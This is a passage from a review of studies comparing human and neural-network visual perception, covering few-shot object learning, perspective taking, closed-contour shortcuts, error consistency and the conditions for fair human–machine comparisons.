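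Lee and DiCarlo report that the best models from the first experiment consistently did worse than people when the picture was blurred or speckled, when parts of the object were missing and when its size changed. They don't report a consistent shortfall for either kind of rotation. The models may still have handled rotation worse than people did, but the pattern suggests that people's advantage after a single example doesn't come mainly from recognising rotated objects better, at least when the network's features stay frozen.

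People's early lead may come partly from practice at the task. Twenty-two people completed all 64 pairs and could have become better at learning new objects in general. Lee and DiCarlo did not model this effect, and each simulated session started with a new readout. Inattention among online participants, however, would have made people look like slower learners than they are.

People also differed reliably from one another. Five of the 22 did significantly better than the best model, averaging 92% over all the pictures, compared with the model's 88%. The model did better than some of the other people.

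### Different rules behind similar scores

Two learners can reach the same accuracy with different rules, and the difference may show only when the test changes. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this using visual perspective taking, the ability to work out what is visible from another position. Each picture showed a green camera and a red ball in a realistic scene, and the task was to judge whether the camera had a clear view of the ball. A second task used the same pictures, but the judgement was which of the two objects was closer to the viewer.

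When only a readout was trained, the best network scored 53.8% on perspective taking, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while twenty people averaged 86.8%. Fine-tuning 317 pre-trained networks on the task, with pictures from a training set of 7,480, brought four of them to human accuracy on pictures of new scenes. The learning rate was 0.00005, a twentieth of the rate Huber and colleagues used. On the question about distance, 97% of the 317 networks did better than people.

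The changed test kept the same question but arranged the objects differently. The viewer's position stayed fixed while the camera and ball moved across the scene in small steps, passing behind an object, so the line between them was clear, then blocked, then clear again. People scored 87% and the best fine-tuned network scored 66%. Linsley and colleagues say the networks fell back to chance, which is too strong for the best one.

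Maps of the areas that most influenced the networks' answers showed that the networks had found the camera and the ball. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on properties such as size and position and did not trace the line of sight, but couldn't identify the exact rule the networks used.

The human side of this comparison is weak, partly because only three people took the changed test. Each person did only one task, after reading instructions and seeing 20 examples, so these three had not learned perspective taking from the basic task. Their score of 87% shows that people can already take another viewpoint, not that they transferred something they had just learned. They were also given instructions, whereas the networks had to infer the question from labelled pictures, and several rules would have fitted those labels.

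Instructions aren't the whole explanation, though. Linsley and colleagues gave ChatGPT4, Gemini and Claude 3 the same instructions and examples that people received, and the models scored between 50% and 52% on the basic task. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found a similar failure with much simpler pictures. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to decide whether a drawing contained a closed outline. The drawings were black lines on grey, with shorter lines scattered around the main outline as distractors. On new drawings of the same kind, the network was right 99.95% of the time and people 88.4%.

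People scored 90.5% with white lines. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, yet it still did well with curved outlines and with outlines that had more sides than any in training. This pattern doesn't match what a person would find easy or hard.

Funke and colleagues tested whether the task required looking at the whole outline by training a second network, BagNet-33, which can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It scored close to 90%. In the training pictures, a short line with a free end occurred only in open outlines, so a small patch was often enough to tell whether the outline was open or closed. The ResNet-50 probably used some other cue, because it succeeded on drawings with short distractors, where BagNet-33 failed.

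Comparing errors picture by picture can reveal such differences without a new test. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recommend error consistency, which measures whether people and networks find the same pictures easy and hard. They consider it a much stricter requirement than equal accuracy. Linsley and colleagues found that nearly all the fine-tuned networks made errors similar to people's in judging distance, but only a handful did in perspective taking.

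### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between people and networks can also come from how researchers test them. In an earlier experiment, researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until people no longer recognised the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71, while machine accuracy on the same crops fell by only 0.14. They concluded that human vision uses features that machines lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure but let a network select its own smallest recognisable crops, as people had done. The network's confidence in the right answer then fell by 0.99, which shows that networks are also sensitive to small losses of detail, though they depend on different details than people do.

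Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does in a particular test (performance). For example, babies probably drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't expect things to fall, since they stare longer at objects that seem to float. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each where identical conditions would be unfair.

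The experiments with new objects and with perspective taking differ a good deal in how far they meet these conditions:

| | Huber and colleagues | Lee and DiCarlo | Linsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned from | 36 pictures, six times | 100 pictures per pair | Instructions and 20 examples |
| What networks learned from | The same 36 pictures | Pictures of the same pairs | A set of 7,480 pictures |
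| Viewing time for people | 0.3 seconds | About 0.2 seconds | Up to 3 seconds |

Prior experience is the hardest condition to match between people and networks. Funke and colleagues argue that tests with few examples can't show how human and machine processing differ, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the tests. Pre-training on ImageNet narrows this difference in experience, as Huber and colleagues intended, but ImageNet consists of still photographs. People have also walked around objects and turned them in their hands. If they recognise a new object from the side after seeing only its front, they may be using what they learned from thousands of other objects.

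Short viewing times make people more comparable to networks that process a picture in a single pass. They may also remove part of what makes people good at recognising unfamiliar views, since Ollikka and colleagues found that people did much worse on odd poses after a brief glimpse. Lee and DiCarlo point out that 200 milliseconds is too short for people to move their eyes in response to the picture, so longer viewing might have widened the difference they found.

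The same feedback may not be equally useful to a person and a network. Being told "wrong" identifies the right answer when there are two options but not when there are three, so it matters that Huber and colleagues also showed the correct name. The person and the network then get the same information, but the training algorithm uses it to calculate a change to every adjustable weight, while the person has about a second to look at a word.

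Lapses of memory and attention lower human scores on both trained and new pictures, which reduces the lag between them. If a person guesses on a fraction $\lambda$ of all trials, the measured lag is $(1-\lambda)$ times the true one. Lapses on a tenth of trials would therefore reduce a true lag of 0.10 to 0.09. Ordinary lapses can't reduce a lag like EfficientNet's to 0.002, but a poor memory for individual pictures could, because it would lower the score only on training pictures. People's small lag would then partly reflect poor memory as well as their ability to generalise.

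A network's failure can also reflect performance rather than a lack of ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank, who showed that a task's extra demands can hide what a model is able to do. Researchers can check for this in a fine-tuned network by training a new readout. They can't do this with people, but they could measure savings in both by comparing how quickly each learns side views of two new objects with and without earlier training on the front views.
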